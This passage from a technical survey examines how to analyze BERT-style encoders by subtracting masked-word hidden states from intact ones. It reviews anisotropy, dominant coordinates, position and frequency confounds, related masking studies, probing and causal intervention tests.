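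To compare layers, they divided each distance by the average distance for random replacements at that layer, measured on a separate set of 3,864 sentences. For synonyms and antonyms of nouns, adjectives and adverbs, this ratio started at about 0.6 to 0.8 and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in later layers. For verbs, it started at around 0.9 and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Hypernyms of nouns, such as "fruit" for "banana", were consistently farther from the original word than synonyms or antonyms, even though a hypernym is still a correct description.

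Periti and colleagues interpret the falling distances as a sign that context has more influence in higher layers. The distances could also fall because higher layers represent related words more alike, whatever the context. They also found that the distance for random replacements stayed about the same at all layers, and concluded that context hardly changes how the models represent a word that doesn't fit. Much of that stability is an artifact, because the normalization divides the distances for random replacements by those for other random replacements. However, they report the same conclusions with a different normalization, based on a special token outside the vocabulary.

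Replacing words in the grid checks whether the difference vectors reflect meaning. If they do, synonyms should be closer together than random words in the same frame. Periti and colleagues' numbers can't serve as reference values because they are based on cosines, which the subtraction can change. A more demanding version compares a word in one frame with its synonym in another, and its result depends on the quality of the masked run.

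Words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors in BERT. For adverbs, antonyms stayed about as close to the original word as synonyms did in all layers. "Warm" and "cold" fit many of the same sentences, so an encoder trained to predict words from context can be expected to represent them alike.

### Vectors crowded in one direction

Cosine similarities are hard to interpret in BERT because even unrelated hidden states tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of a word whose vectors have an average cosine of 0.95 across sentences. If the average cosine between random words is 0.99, that word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words are, despite the high score.

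Ethayarajh corrects cosine similarities by subtracting the average cosine of random word pairs at the same layer. After this correction, a word's similarity to itself across sentences still fell with depth in BERT. Words from the same sentence were also more similar to each other than random words were, at every layer. Random pairs usually come from different sentences, so they are too easy a baseline for the grid, and different words in the same frame are a harder one.

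The same paper is often cited for the finding that a single fixed vector can explain less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's hidden states. Ethayarajh also corrected this figure, by taking the share explained by the best single direction for one word and subtracting the share that the best single direction explains for a random collection of words. The 19 to 38 percent for words in Houghton and colleagues' models measures something else, so the two results don't contradict each other.

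Difference vectors need their own baseline, because the subtraction removes any direction the two runs share but can add a direction that comes from the mask token. Subtracting the grid's average difference vector first removes the constant part of this added direction.

### A few dominant coordinates

Much of the crowding comes from a few coordinates with very large values. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 was the smallest of the 768 in 96.6 percent of BERT-base's hidden states. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 was the largest in every hidden state, and coordinate 77 was the smallest in 88 percent.

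A single extreme coordinate can greatly increase the cosine between two vectors. If their other 767 coordinates are unrelated and typically about 0.5 in size, but the last is −10 in both, the cosine is about 0.34 instead of zero. When Luo and colleagues set the extreme coordinates to zero, the directions of the hidden states became almost evenly spread, and the same word became more similar to itself across sentences. Some of the apparent influence of context therefore came from these coordinates. BERT's best accuracy at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences also rose slightly, from 67.5 to 68.4 percent.

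*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five such coordinates dominated cosine similarity in every model it tested. It corrects for this by standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), which made cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses the anisotropy of the unmodified vectors to choose between cosine and a rank-based metric, which limits the influence of extreme values.

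An extreme value that is the same in both runs cancels in the subtraction, so this problem may affect difference vectors less. But coordinates with extreme values also vary more than others, and that variation can remain after the subtraction. The means and standard deviations for standardizing should therefore come from the difference vectors, not the raw states. Reporting results with and without standardizing is useful because its effect depends on the measure. In Pythia 1.4B, standardizing barely changed the interaction's share of the structure that word and class explain (0.242 with it, 0.238 without), but it cut the class effect from 0.124 to 0.086.

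### Position, frequency and number of pieces

Researchers disagree about where the dominant coordinates come from. Luo and colleagues attribute them to position, since the same coordinates are extreme in some of the learned position vectors and disappeared when they trained a RoBERTa without position vectors. However, that model hardly worked as a language model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, so other differences could explain the result. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the dominant coordinates to how often each token occurs in the training data, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that in newer language models they help to predict frequent words.

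Position and frequency can both make difference vectors appear to reflect the word when they don't. Position is easy to control in the grid by placing the open slot at the same position in every frame or by spreading the positions evenly. It is a bigger problem in ordinary text, where some words tend to occur early in a sentence and others late. Subtraction cancels the average effect of position, but not the part that varies with the word or the context.

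Song and Zhong found that position effects in BERT occupy only about 12 or 13 dimensions and are nearly orthogonal to context effects. One could therefore estimate these dimensions and remove them from the difference vectors with little risk of removing much else. Newer encoders may not need this step, because many use rotary or relative position methods, which apply position only while computing attention instead of adding a position vector to the hidden state. *Give it Space!* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) compares small encoders trained with different position methods. The rotary and relative encoders retained little information about where a token stood in a document's structure. The encoder with learned position vectors, like BERT's, retained more but lost most of it in the final layer.

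Frequency is harder to control because it is a property of the word. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira report that in layer 6 of BERT-base, the hidden states of "once" and "winked" have almost the same average squared length, at 494 and 486. Variation around the word's own average accounts for 254 of this for "once" and 81 for "winked". Across the vocabulary, this variation increases with frequency. BERT's layer normalization keeps the total length about the same for all words, so a word that varies more must have an average closer to zero.

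A rare word may therefore look more consistent across frames than a common one, whether or not the subtraction works. The simplest correction is to choose words of similar frequency, or to compare words only within frequency bands. For the synonym check, the random words should match the synonyms in frequency.

The masked input has one mask token for each subword piece, so a word probe could succeed partly by recognizing the number of mask tokens. Averaging over the pieces also changes the vector's length. If a word's two difference vectors are equally long and at right angles, their average is only 71 percent as long as each. Wu and colleagues mask all pieces of a split word and average the effect over them, and Periti and colleagues average the hidden states, but neither step removes information about the number of pieces. One can remove it by restricting the grid to one-token words or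 by running the checks separately for words with one, two and three pieces.

### Averaging over many contexts

If individual difference vectors contain too much interaction to be useful, averaging a word's vectors over many frames can bring out what they have in common. Let a be the length of the word part and s the typical length of the interaction. If the interactions in different frames are unrelated, the averages from two separate sets of n frames have an expected cosine of about

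a² / (a² + s²/n)

If the interaction is three times as long as the word part, two single difference vectors of the same word have a cosine of about 0.10, but two averages over 96 frames each have a cosine of about 0.91. The average reliably describes the word even though each vector in it is mostly interaction. A high cosine between averages is therefore no evidence that a single difference vector reflects the word, so it makes sense to report both cosines.

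Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) used this approach on image encoders in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, to test whether models trained only on pictures, without captions or labels, learn anything about the meaning of written words. They printed each of 1,481 words and 80 made-up words on the same 96 photographs. For each image, they made a control from the same photograph, with a scrambled texture in place of the letters. They subtracted the control's vector from the word image's vector, averaged the differences over the 96 photographs, and then subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary.

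In DINOv3-H, one of the two largest models in its family, a country's capital was among the ten nearest words for 60 percent of the 60 countries tested, compared with 1.7 percent in an untrained network. DINOv3-H had the right synonym among the ten nearest words only 6 percent of the time, but a word with one letter changed, such as "touch" for "torch", 61 percent of the time. Without the spelling comparison, one could easily have mistaken groups of similar-looking words for groups with related meanings. Spelling is less of a concern in BERT, which doesn't receive the letters of a one-token word, but words grouped by frequency or number of pieces can also be mistaken for words with related meanings.

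Gjølbye and colleagues also averaged the word images without subtracting the controls, and reached the same qualitative conclusions. This is expected because a control shared by all words cancels when one subtracts the vocabulary average, much as the masked state cancels within a frame. Their controls cancelled only approximately, because each one scrambled its own word's letters and so differed somewhat from the others. For one-token words in a full grid of frames, the masked states would cancel exactly, and the masked runs would not change the final averages.

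In ordinary text, each word has its own set of sentences, so the masked states no longer cancel. A raw average for "soup" would include whatever is typical of sentences about food. Collecting more sentences wouldn't remove this part, because it doesn't vary randomly around zero. Subtracting the masked states can remove much of it, to the extent that the grid has shown them to be a good substitute for the frame averages. Averaging also mixes a word's senses. The average for "bank" lies between the financial and riverside senses, depending on how often each occurs in the sample, so words with several senses need a separate average for each.

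## What have studies found by comparing masked and unmasked representations?

Nobody seems to have run these checks on difference vectors from masked words. Researchers have compared intact and masked hidden states for other purposes, but most kept one number per comparison, such as a cosine, a distance or a classifier's loss of accuracy. Their results give some idea of how much the two states have in common, and so how much the subtraction removes.

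### Close relatives of the difference vector

The nearest match is the word score in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*. Before the method reduces a word's contribution to one number, that contribution is a full vector cᵢ of Shapley values, one for each coordinate of the sentence vector s. These vectors add up to the total effect of masking every word:

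s(x) − s(all masked) = Σᵢ cᵢ

Each cᵢ is thus an averaged difference vector, but the score keeps only its length, divided by the average length in the sentence.

Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, compared masked and intact states at the word's own position. They used sentences with labeled word senses and computed the cosine between the last-layer states of two words used in the same sense. The words could be the same or different, such as "levels" and "layers" of meaning. They then masked both words and recomputed the cosine.

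| Model | Same word, intact | Same word, masked | Different words, intact | Different words, masked | Random words, intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

SenseBERT is a version of BERT that was also trained to predict broad categories of word sense. Hiding the words lowered the cosine by only 0.02 to 0.05, so the contexts alone produced fairly similar states. However, the random baseline uses visible words, which makes it too easy to exceed in the masked columns. Masked states share a component that comes from the mask token, so two random masked positions could well have a cosine above 0.47 in BERT.

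These averages don't determine how similar the difference vectors would be. Call the intact states h₁ and h₂ and the masked ones m₁ and m₂. The dot product of the two difference vectors is

(h₁ − m₁) · (h₂ − m₂) = h₁·h₂ + m₁·m₂ − h₁·m₂ − m₁·h₂

Suppose all four states have length 1 and each intact state has a cosine of 0.8 with its own masked state. The first two terms are BERT's 0.67 and 0.64. If the last two, the cross terms, are 0.60 each, the difference vectors have a cosine of 0.28, but if they are 0.50 each, the cosine is 0.78. Wang and Zhang had no reason to report the cross terms, but they would be easy to compute from the same hidden states.

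*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* grouped masked and intact vectors by linguistic category and found that the choice between them affected whether the categories emerged in earlier or later layers. This makes sense because information about a word's category is present at level 0 when the word is visible, but has to come from the context when it is masked. The category should therefore make up less of the difference vector in upper layers, where the masked state may contain it too.

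### Averaging the two states

Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021), in *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering*, averaged the masked and unmasked representations of verbs to cluster their occurrences by semantic frame. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word evokes, whereas "frame" elsewhere in this text means a sentence with an open slot. For example, "get" in "get more money" and "acquire" in "acquired more than 100 works" both evoke the Getting frame, but "get" in "get there" evokes Arriving.

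BERT's intact states are poorly suited to this, because the occurrences of "get" and "acquire" lie farther apart than the different uses of "get" do. Yamada and colleagues therefore used a weighted average of the intact and masked states, which can be rewritten with the difference vector d:

(1 − α) h(x) + α h(x∖i) = h(x) − α d

Averaging the two states, with weight α on the masked one, subtracts α times the difference vector from the word's unmasked state. At α = 1, only the masked state is left.

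They tested this on 47,499 FrameNet sentences with 1,017 verbs and 393 semantic frames, and used 255 other verbs to choose α. Their method first clusters each verb's occurrences separately, then averages the vectors in each cluster and groups these averages across verbs. The best α was between 0.6 and 0.9 in all six versions of this two-step method. The best version used 0.7 and had an F-score of 64.4. When they clustered all occurrences in one step instead, the best α was 0 and the F-score was at most 45.6.

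Adding context back helped because the task depends on what "get" and "acquire" have in common, while the difference vector for "get" mostly contains what distinguishes it from other words that fit the sentence, including "acquire". But the best α stayed below 1, so the verb itself added something useful. The one-step method may not have benefited because a single masked state also reflects incidental details of its sentence, which averaging over many sentences reduces. The clustering method also changed between the scores of 64.4 and 45.6, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of masking.

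Yamada and colleagues used only masked states in the first step, reasoning that masking shouldn't matter when all the occurrences have the same verb. This is exactly true if the verb's difference vector is the same in every sentence, because the unmasked states are then the masked states shifted by a constant. If the verb interacts with its context, the two sets of states could form different clusters. Running the first step on both sets would test how large the interaction is, with little extra computation.

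### Grammar without the word

A drop in a probe's accuracy measures something more specific than a cosine does. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* covers 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as identifying the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". The probes took a learned weighted sum of all layers as input. The researchers then altered the sentences in several ways and trained new probes for each alteration.

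| Input | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 90.4% | 91.8% | 85.0% |
| Target word masked | 75.8% | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Two words on each side masked | 86.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Word order shuffled | 84.6% | 86.1% | 83.4% |

The character network, a recurrent network trained only on the probing data, lost almost 25 points without the target word. The pretrained encoders lost 12 to 15, so they could infer much more of the missing word's grammar from its context. However, 60 percent of the tasks had only two possible answers, so even a probe with no information would often be right.

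The effects varied widely between languages. In the Uralic family, which includes Finnish and Hungarian, masking the target word cut accuracy by more than 20 percent of its original value, while shuffling the sentence had almost no effect. The pattern was reversed for Hindi and Urdu, where masking the target changed accuracy little on average. In their case tasks, masking the two words after the target cut accuracy by over 20 percent. German nouns get much of their case information from the preceding article. Because of these differences, a Finnish noun's difference vector should contain much more information about case than a Hindi noun's, even if the encoder represents case equally well in both languages.

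The same study shows how much a target word's measured contribution depends on which other words are visible. Masking only the target cut multilingual BERT's accuracy by about 16 percent, but Shapley averaging attributed to the target 59 percent of the accuracy gained over a fully masked input. The two figures use different scales, but they also differ because the context can often make up for the missing word when only the target is masked.

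The researchers used one mask token for each target word, although multilingual BERT split these words into 3.1 pieces on average. In early experiments, using one mask token per piece made a negligible difference. This is mild evidence that a single mask is adequate for split words, but the extra masks could still change the hidden state in ways that don't affect a probe for grammar.

### Removing the word and the context separately

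Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested whether hidden states reflect relations between word meanings. They used ModernBERT-large, a recent encoder; LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model; and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which reads from left to right. Their probe took the last-layer states of two nouns from different sentences, e(w) and e(v), and gave each relation r a score:

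score(r) = e(w)ᵀ Wᵣ e(v)

where Wᵣ is a learned matrix. The possible relations included synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, wholes and "unrelated". The training and test nouns had no dictionary forms in common, so the probe could not simply memorize which words go together.

Cao and colleagues removed the word by replacing it with a mask token. LLaMA has no mask token, so they used the state of the preceding token instead. They removed the context by making every token attend either only to itself or equally to all tokens. They used a separate probe for each of the six combinations of word (visible or hidden) and attention (normal, self-only or uniform). The word loss is the average fall in F1 from hiding the word, across the three attention settings. The context loss is the average fall in F1 from altering attention, across the visible and hidden conditions.

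| Relation | ModernBERT: word / context | LLaDA: word / context | LLaMA: word / context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broader term | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| Whole | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| Synonym | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Antonym | 0.01 / 0.06 | −0.01 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Unrelated | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.16 |

Context mattered more in ModernBERT and LLaDA, and the word mattered more in LLaMA. Cao and colleagues suggest that the training objectives explain this, since the first two models learned to predict words from context on both sides. The removal method could also contribute, because the mask token's representation in ModernBERT can use the whole sentence, while the representation of the token before the target in LLaMA can use only the words up to that point. ModernBERT is also much smaller, with 395 million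 parameters compared with 8 billion for each of the other two.

The pattern changed for indirect relations, such as "gym" and "object", which are linked through "building". For indirect broader terms, ModernBERT's score fell by 0.10 without the word and by 0.06 without the context. Cao and colleagues suggest that context helps less here because a very general word like "object" appears in contexts that have little in common with those of "gym".

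These losses measure the contents of the difference vector only indirectly. Two of the three comparisons behind the word loss use altered attention, while the difference vector compares the masked and intact word in an otherwise normal run. The models also never encountered altered attention in training, so some of the context loss may come from disrupting the network. The probes were also weak even on intact input. After subtracting the scores of probes trained on random vectors, ModernBERT's intact score was 0.42 for unrelated pairs, but for the relations it ranged only from 0.07 for antonyms to 0.23 for broader terms, so some relations had little to lose.

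### Measuring a word's effect on another word

Perturbed Masking, the method of Wu and colleagues, measures how much word j affects BERT's prediction of word i. It first masks word i, so that the state at position i has to come from the context, and then masks word j as well. The impact of j on i is the distance between the two states at position i in the last layer, L:

f(i, j) = ‖ h(x∖i, i, L) − h(x∖ij, i, L) ‖

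Wu and colleagues kept only the length of the difference vector for word j, read at position i in a sentence where word i was already masked. As an alternative, they measured how much masking j changed the probability of the original word i. Analyzing a sentence of 20 one-token words takes 210 encoder runs, 20 with one word masked and 190 with two.

Wu and colleagues then turned the impacts into dependency trees, in which each word is attached to another word, its head. For example, "different" is the head of the other words in "this will be a little different". The method needs no training on grammar, although they gave it and all the baselines the correct root of each tree. The table shows the percentage of words attached to the correct head.

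| Method | Short Wall Street Journal sentences | PUD treebank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, distance between states | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, change in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Always choose the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Always choose the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT, same method | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The large gap between trained and untrained BERT shows that the impacts reflect something learned in training. But the best trees were only 7 to 9 points better than always choosing the next word, and Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned mostly simple, local relations. Some of the errors are differences in convention. In "on Sunday", for example, the method chose "on" as the head, while the treebank has "Sunday". When Wu and colleagues ignored the direction of the links, the lead over the next-word baseline on PUD grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points.

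The distance between representations gave better syntax trees than the change in a word's probability, although both measures came from the same model runs. The hidden states therefore contained information about syntax that the probability of one word did not capture. The direction of the difference might add more information, for instance by distinguishing a subject's effect on a verb from an adverb's.

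Wu and colleagues also applied the method to whole documents, masking spans of text instead of single words and averaging the states in each span. With BERT, the method attached about 34 percent of spans correctly, compared with 6.3 percent with untrained BERT. Attaching every span to the previous one was correct for 41.5 percent.

Wu and colleagues found that their imperfect trees could still be useful to a classifier that judges the sentiment toward one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as a restaurant's salads. With these trees, the classifier's accuracy was 75.99 percent on laptop reviews and 81.21 percent on restaurant reviews, about the same as with trees from a standard parser (76.08 and 80.98). But trees that just linked neighboring words came close, at 74.39 and 80.82, so the task did not depend much on syntax.

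*Ditto* used the same impacts to find which words most affect the rest of the sentence. It averaged each word's impact over all positions and compared the result with TF-IDF, a standard weight that is high for words that are rare in other texts. The rank correlation was 0.57 for BERT, 0.70 for Sentence-BERT and 0.22 for Electra. Training BERT to produce sentence vectors seems to increase the influence of informative words. The low figure for Electra is harder to interpret because the part of Electra that people use as an encoder was trained without mask tokens.

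### Masking connectives in sentence vectors

Li, Allein and colleagues studied connectives, words such as "because" and "although" that link clauses, in *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023). They masked one connective at a time in the input to nine sentence encoders, ranging from simple averages of word vectors to BERT. They then measured how much this changed the error rate of a simple classifier that used the sentence vectors to judge sentiment, recognize paraphrases or detect swapped clauses (as in "I am sick because I go to the doctor").

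Masking a connective raised the error rate overall. The largest increases were for "though" and "instead", and masking connectives of contrast generally raised the error rate more than masking "and" or "also". This might suggest that the encoders represent how the clauses relate.

However, the effect was about as large in encoders that average word vectors. In an average, replacing "instead" with a mask token changes the sum of the word vectors by the same amount in every sentence, so the sentence vector can't represent how "instead" affects the two clauses. These encoders performed close to chance on swapped clauses, with error rates of 46 to 50 percent, compared with 29 percent for the larger BERT.

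Li and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the data. In one set of film reviews, 58 percent of those containing "instead" were negative and only 20 percent were positive, so the word can help even a classifier that ignores its grammatical role. A drop in accuracy after masking can therefore show that a word was useful without showing that the encoder understood it in context. Comparing BERT with a plain average of word vectors is a good way to separate usefulness from understanding in context, and it would also work for sentence readouts.

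### What context adds to a word

In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2022) asked the reverse question of how much a word's hidden state reveals about the words around it. They ran "Buddy chased the cat" through an encoder and stored the states of "Buddy" at every layer. They then ran the sentence again with all the other words masked, inserted the stored states at the position of "Buddy", and checked the probability of "chased" at its original position.

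The baseline was the probability of "chased" from an input made entirely of mask tokens, with no position information. If p is the probability with "Buddy" and q is the baseline, the score is the log odds ratio:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] − ln [ q / (1 − q) ]

For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a score of about 2.3. Kim and colleagues computed this score for all word pairs in 10,000 sentences, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Scores were higher for words that were close together or directly linked in the dependency tree. But the original word was among the top ten predictions only 22 percent of the time for BERT and 8 percent for the other two models, so a neighboring word could rarely be recovered exactly from a state.

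Much of the gain came from the word's input vector rather than from context. When Kim and colleagues inserted only the input vector of "Buddy", with its token and position parts, the predictions were often as good as with the stored states. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the stored states generally didn't improve the predictions or made them worse. The predictions got worse mainly for pairs such as "United States", where one word is already enough to predict the other. In BERT, the stored states helped most with ambiguous fragments, such as recognizing that "m" or "re" belonged to a contraction and needed an apostrophe.

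Kim and colleagues suspect that the result comes from transplanting a state into a nearly empty sentence, which none of the models encountered in training. They don't conclude that context is useless, since many other studies show the opposite. But the experiment raises a problem for interpreting any word's effect on its neighbors, including a difference vector read at [CLS] or at another word. A large effect of "United" on the slot for "States" may only reflect how often the two words occur together.

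### Which results depend on the method?

The studies differ in what they removed and in what they kept from the comparison.

| Study | What changed between runs | What the study kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* | Words masked in many combinations | Length of a difference vector |
| Wang and Zhang | Target word masked | Cosine between sentences |
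| Yamada and colleagues | Target verb masked | Weighted average of both states |
| *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* | Target or context words masked | Loss in probe accuracy |
| Cao and colleagues | Target word masked, attention altered, or both | Loss in probe F1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Second word masked | Distance, or change in probability |
| Li and colleagues | Connective masked | Change in error rate |
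| Kim and colleagues | One word's state inserted among mask tokens | Log odds ratio |

Studies using very different methods found that a masked position contains much of what the missing word would have contributed. Masked states for words used in the same sense resembled each other, probes could still identify most grammatical tags, and verb clusters improved when the masked state had most of the weight. Subtracting the masked state therefore removes both the context and whatever part of the word's own meaning or grammar the context makes predictable, such as the plural of "keys" in "The keys are here".

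The studies also largely agree that words mostly affect their neighbors. Wu and colleagues' trees captured mainly local relations, Kim and colleagues' scores fell with distance, and Shapley values in the morphosyntactic tasks were lower for words farther from the target. These results support reading the difference vector at nearby words, as well as at the target's own position and [CLS].

Studies give no general answer to whether the word or its context matters more. For grammatical tags, masking the target word did more damage than masking four of its neighbors. But for most word relations in ModernBERT, altering attention did more damage than masking the word. These results don't conflict, because the studies tested different properties and removed context in different ways.

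The size of the effect also depends heavily on the measure. Masking lowered Wang and Zhang's cosines by a few hundredths, but it lowered the accuracy of the grammatical probes by 12 to 15 points. The models and data differed, but a similar gap could arise even within one model, because a cosine depends on all 768 coordinates while a probe can rely on a few directions. A small change in cosine is therefore weak evidence that a word contributes little.

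## Does the vector show what the encoder represents?

Suppose the difference vectors of plural nouns form one cluster and those of singular nouns form another. Concluding from this that BERT represents grammatical number involves four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The word changes the hidden state | A difference vector that isn't zero |
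| The change contains information about number | A probe that predicts number from the difference vectors of new words |
| BERT uses this information | Predictions that shift as expected when someone edits it |
| BERT represents number as people understand it | The same behavior with unfamiliar words and constructions, including those where simpler cues fail |

The subtraction alone supports only the first claim. The two runs differ in a single word, so nothing else could have caused the change.

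The second claim is weaker than it sounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. So a successful probe mainly shows that the information is easy to extract.

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the smallest number of dimensions from which a probe could predict 45 part-of-speech tags almost as well as from BERT's full hidden states. They needed only 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the layer. When they gave each word an arbitrary label instead, they needed between 26 and 256. So BERT stores parts of speech compactly, but this doesn't establish that it uses them.

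### Information that goes unused

A probe can succeed by using information that doesn't affect the encoder's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by removing a property from BERT's final hidden states and checking whether BERT could still predict words.

Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for unmasked text, where BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any deletion.

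| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
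| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt word prediction. However, the last layer may be too late to test phrase boundaries, because BERT could have used them in earlier layers.

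Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time, and the results depended on whether the words were masked. Removing coarse part of speech did the most damage in layer 11 when the words were visible, but around layer 3 and in layer 12 when they were masked. Later layers also recovered the property better when the word was visible. In that case, after removal from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When the word was masked, removal from layer 2 left later probes with an accuracy of just 33 to 42 percent. One likely reason is that BERT can work out the part of speech again from a visible word's identity.

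The subtraction treats the hidden states from the masked and intact runs as comparable, but a part-of-speech direction in the layer 3 difference vector may matter a great deal in the masked run and very little in the intact one. A test of whether BERT uses that direction should therefore cover both runs. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the two settings, because they removed a different number of dimensions in each.

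*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table and found that INLP removes too much. INLP failed the random control for two of them. For fine part of speech on unmasked text, INLP reduced word-prediction accuracy to 14.6 percent, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it even further, to 4.9 percent. Mean projection, which removes one direction per label, left accuracy at 65.4 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for its random control. BERT therefore does use part of speech to predict words, but removing this information lowers accuracy by closer to 29 points than the 82 first reported. Results were similar overall on masked inputs, where mean projection cut accuracy from 57.0 to 34.2 percent.

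*LEACE* (2023) introduced another precise removal method and repeated the layer-by-layer test on unmasked text. It again found the largest effect in layer 11. The contrasting result for masked text still seems to depend on INLP.

Mean projection is easy to apply to difference vectors, because each of its directions is the average state for one label minus the average for all the others. The subtraction changes these directions only in ordinary text, as is also true of a word's average over many contexts. In such text, it should remove much of the difference between the typical contexts of, for example, determiners and nouns.

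### Masking as an intervention

The objection to probing applies only partly to the subtraction, because masking is an intervention. If the verb in "The keys on the table are old" is masked, and masking "keys" as well lowers the probability of "are", then BERT used "keys" to predict the verb.

"Keys" is a plural noun, is fairly common, and names a small metal object. Masking removes all of these properties at once, so the experiment shows that the word has a causal effect but not which property is responsible. Replacing "keys" with "key" narrows the possibilities, although the two words still differ in frequency and in the phrases they belong to. Averaging over many such pairs reduces the influence of differences peculiar to any one pair.

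### Adding the vector to another sentence

A more direct test is to edit a hidden state and let the encoder continue from there. No study seems to have done this with difference vectors from masked words, but the procedure is simple:

1. Compute the difference vector for "keys" at some layer in "She lost the keys".
2. Run "The ___ on the table ___ old" up to that layer, with mask tokens in both slots.
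3. Add the vector to the hidden state in the first slot, then run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the log odds of "are" against "is" in the second slot with those from an unedited run and from a run with "keys" really in the first slot.

In an invented example, the log odds are 0.2 without the edit, 2.3 with it, and 3.2 with the real word. The edit raises the log odds by 2.1 and the real word raises them by 3.0, so the edit recovers 70 percent of the word's effect.

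If w is the word, c the sentence that supplied the vector and k the sentence that receives it, the edited state differs from the real one by

[h(m, k) + d(w, c)] − h(w, k) = d(w, c) − d(w, k)

The error equals the difference between the word's two difference vectors, so the test measures whether the mismatch between them affects predictions, which cosine similarity can't measure.

Even a sentence's own difference vector may not recover the full effect, because the edit changes only one position, while in the intact run the other positions have already received information about "keys" in the lower layers. The result with the sentence's own vector is therefore a fairer upper limit than 100 percent.

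Success with "keys" would show that later layers can use the vector in a new sentence. To test number specifically, one can average the plural-minus-singular difference over many noun pairs other than "key" and "keys", then add the result to the state of "key". BERT's prediction for the verb should shift toward "are", and its other predictions should stay about the same. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful control.

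### Removing a direction

The opposite test removes a direction and checks whether predictions suffer. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h̄ is the average hidden state, the edited state is

h − [u · (h − h̄)] u

This gives every word the same average value along u and leaves all other directions alone.

| Result | Natural reading | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the vector shifts the prediction | Later layers respond to this information | The edited state is unlike any that real text produces |
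| Adding it does nothing | Later layers ignore the information | Wrong layer or length, or too much interaction with the original sentence |
| Removal does more damage than random removal | The encoder relies on this direction | A correlated property shares the direction |
| Removal does nothing | The encoder doesn't need the direction | The information exists elsewhere, or later layers recover it |

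The alternative explanation in the last row is plausible for BERT. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for the directions that encode gender in the [CLS] states of short biographies. Two methods found different sets of directions, and each set was enough to predict gender as accurately as the full state. Removing the directions found by an ordinary classifier left much of the information behind. So if removing a single direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the property.

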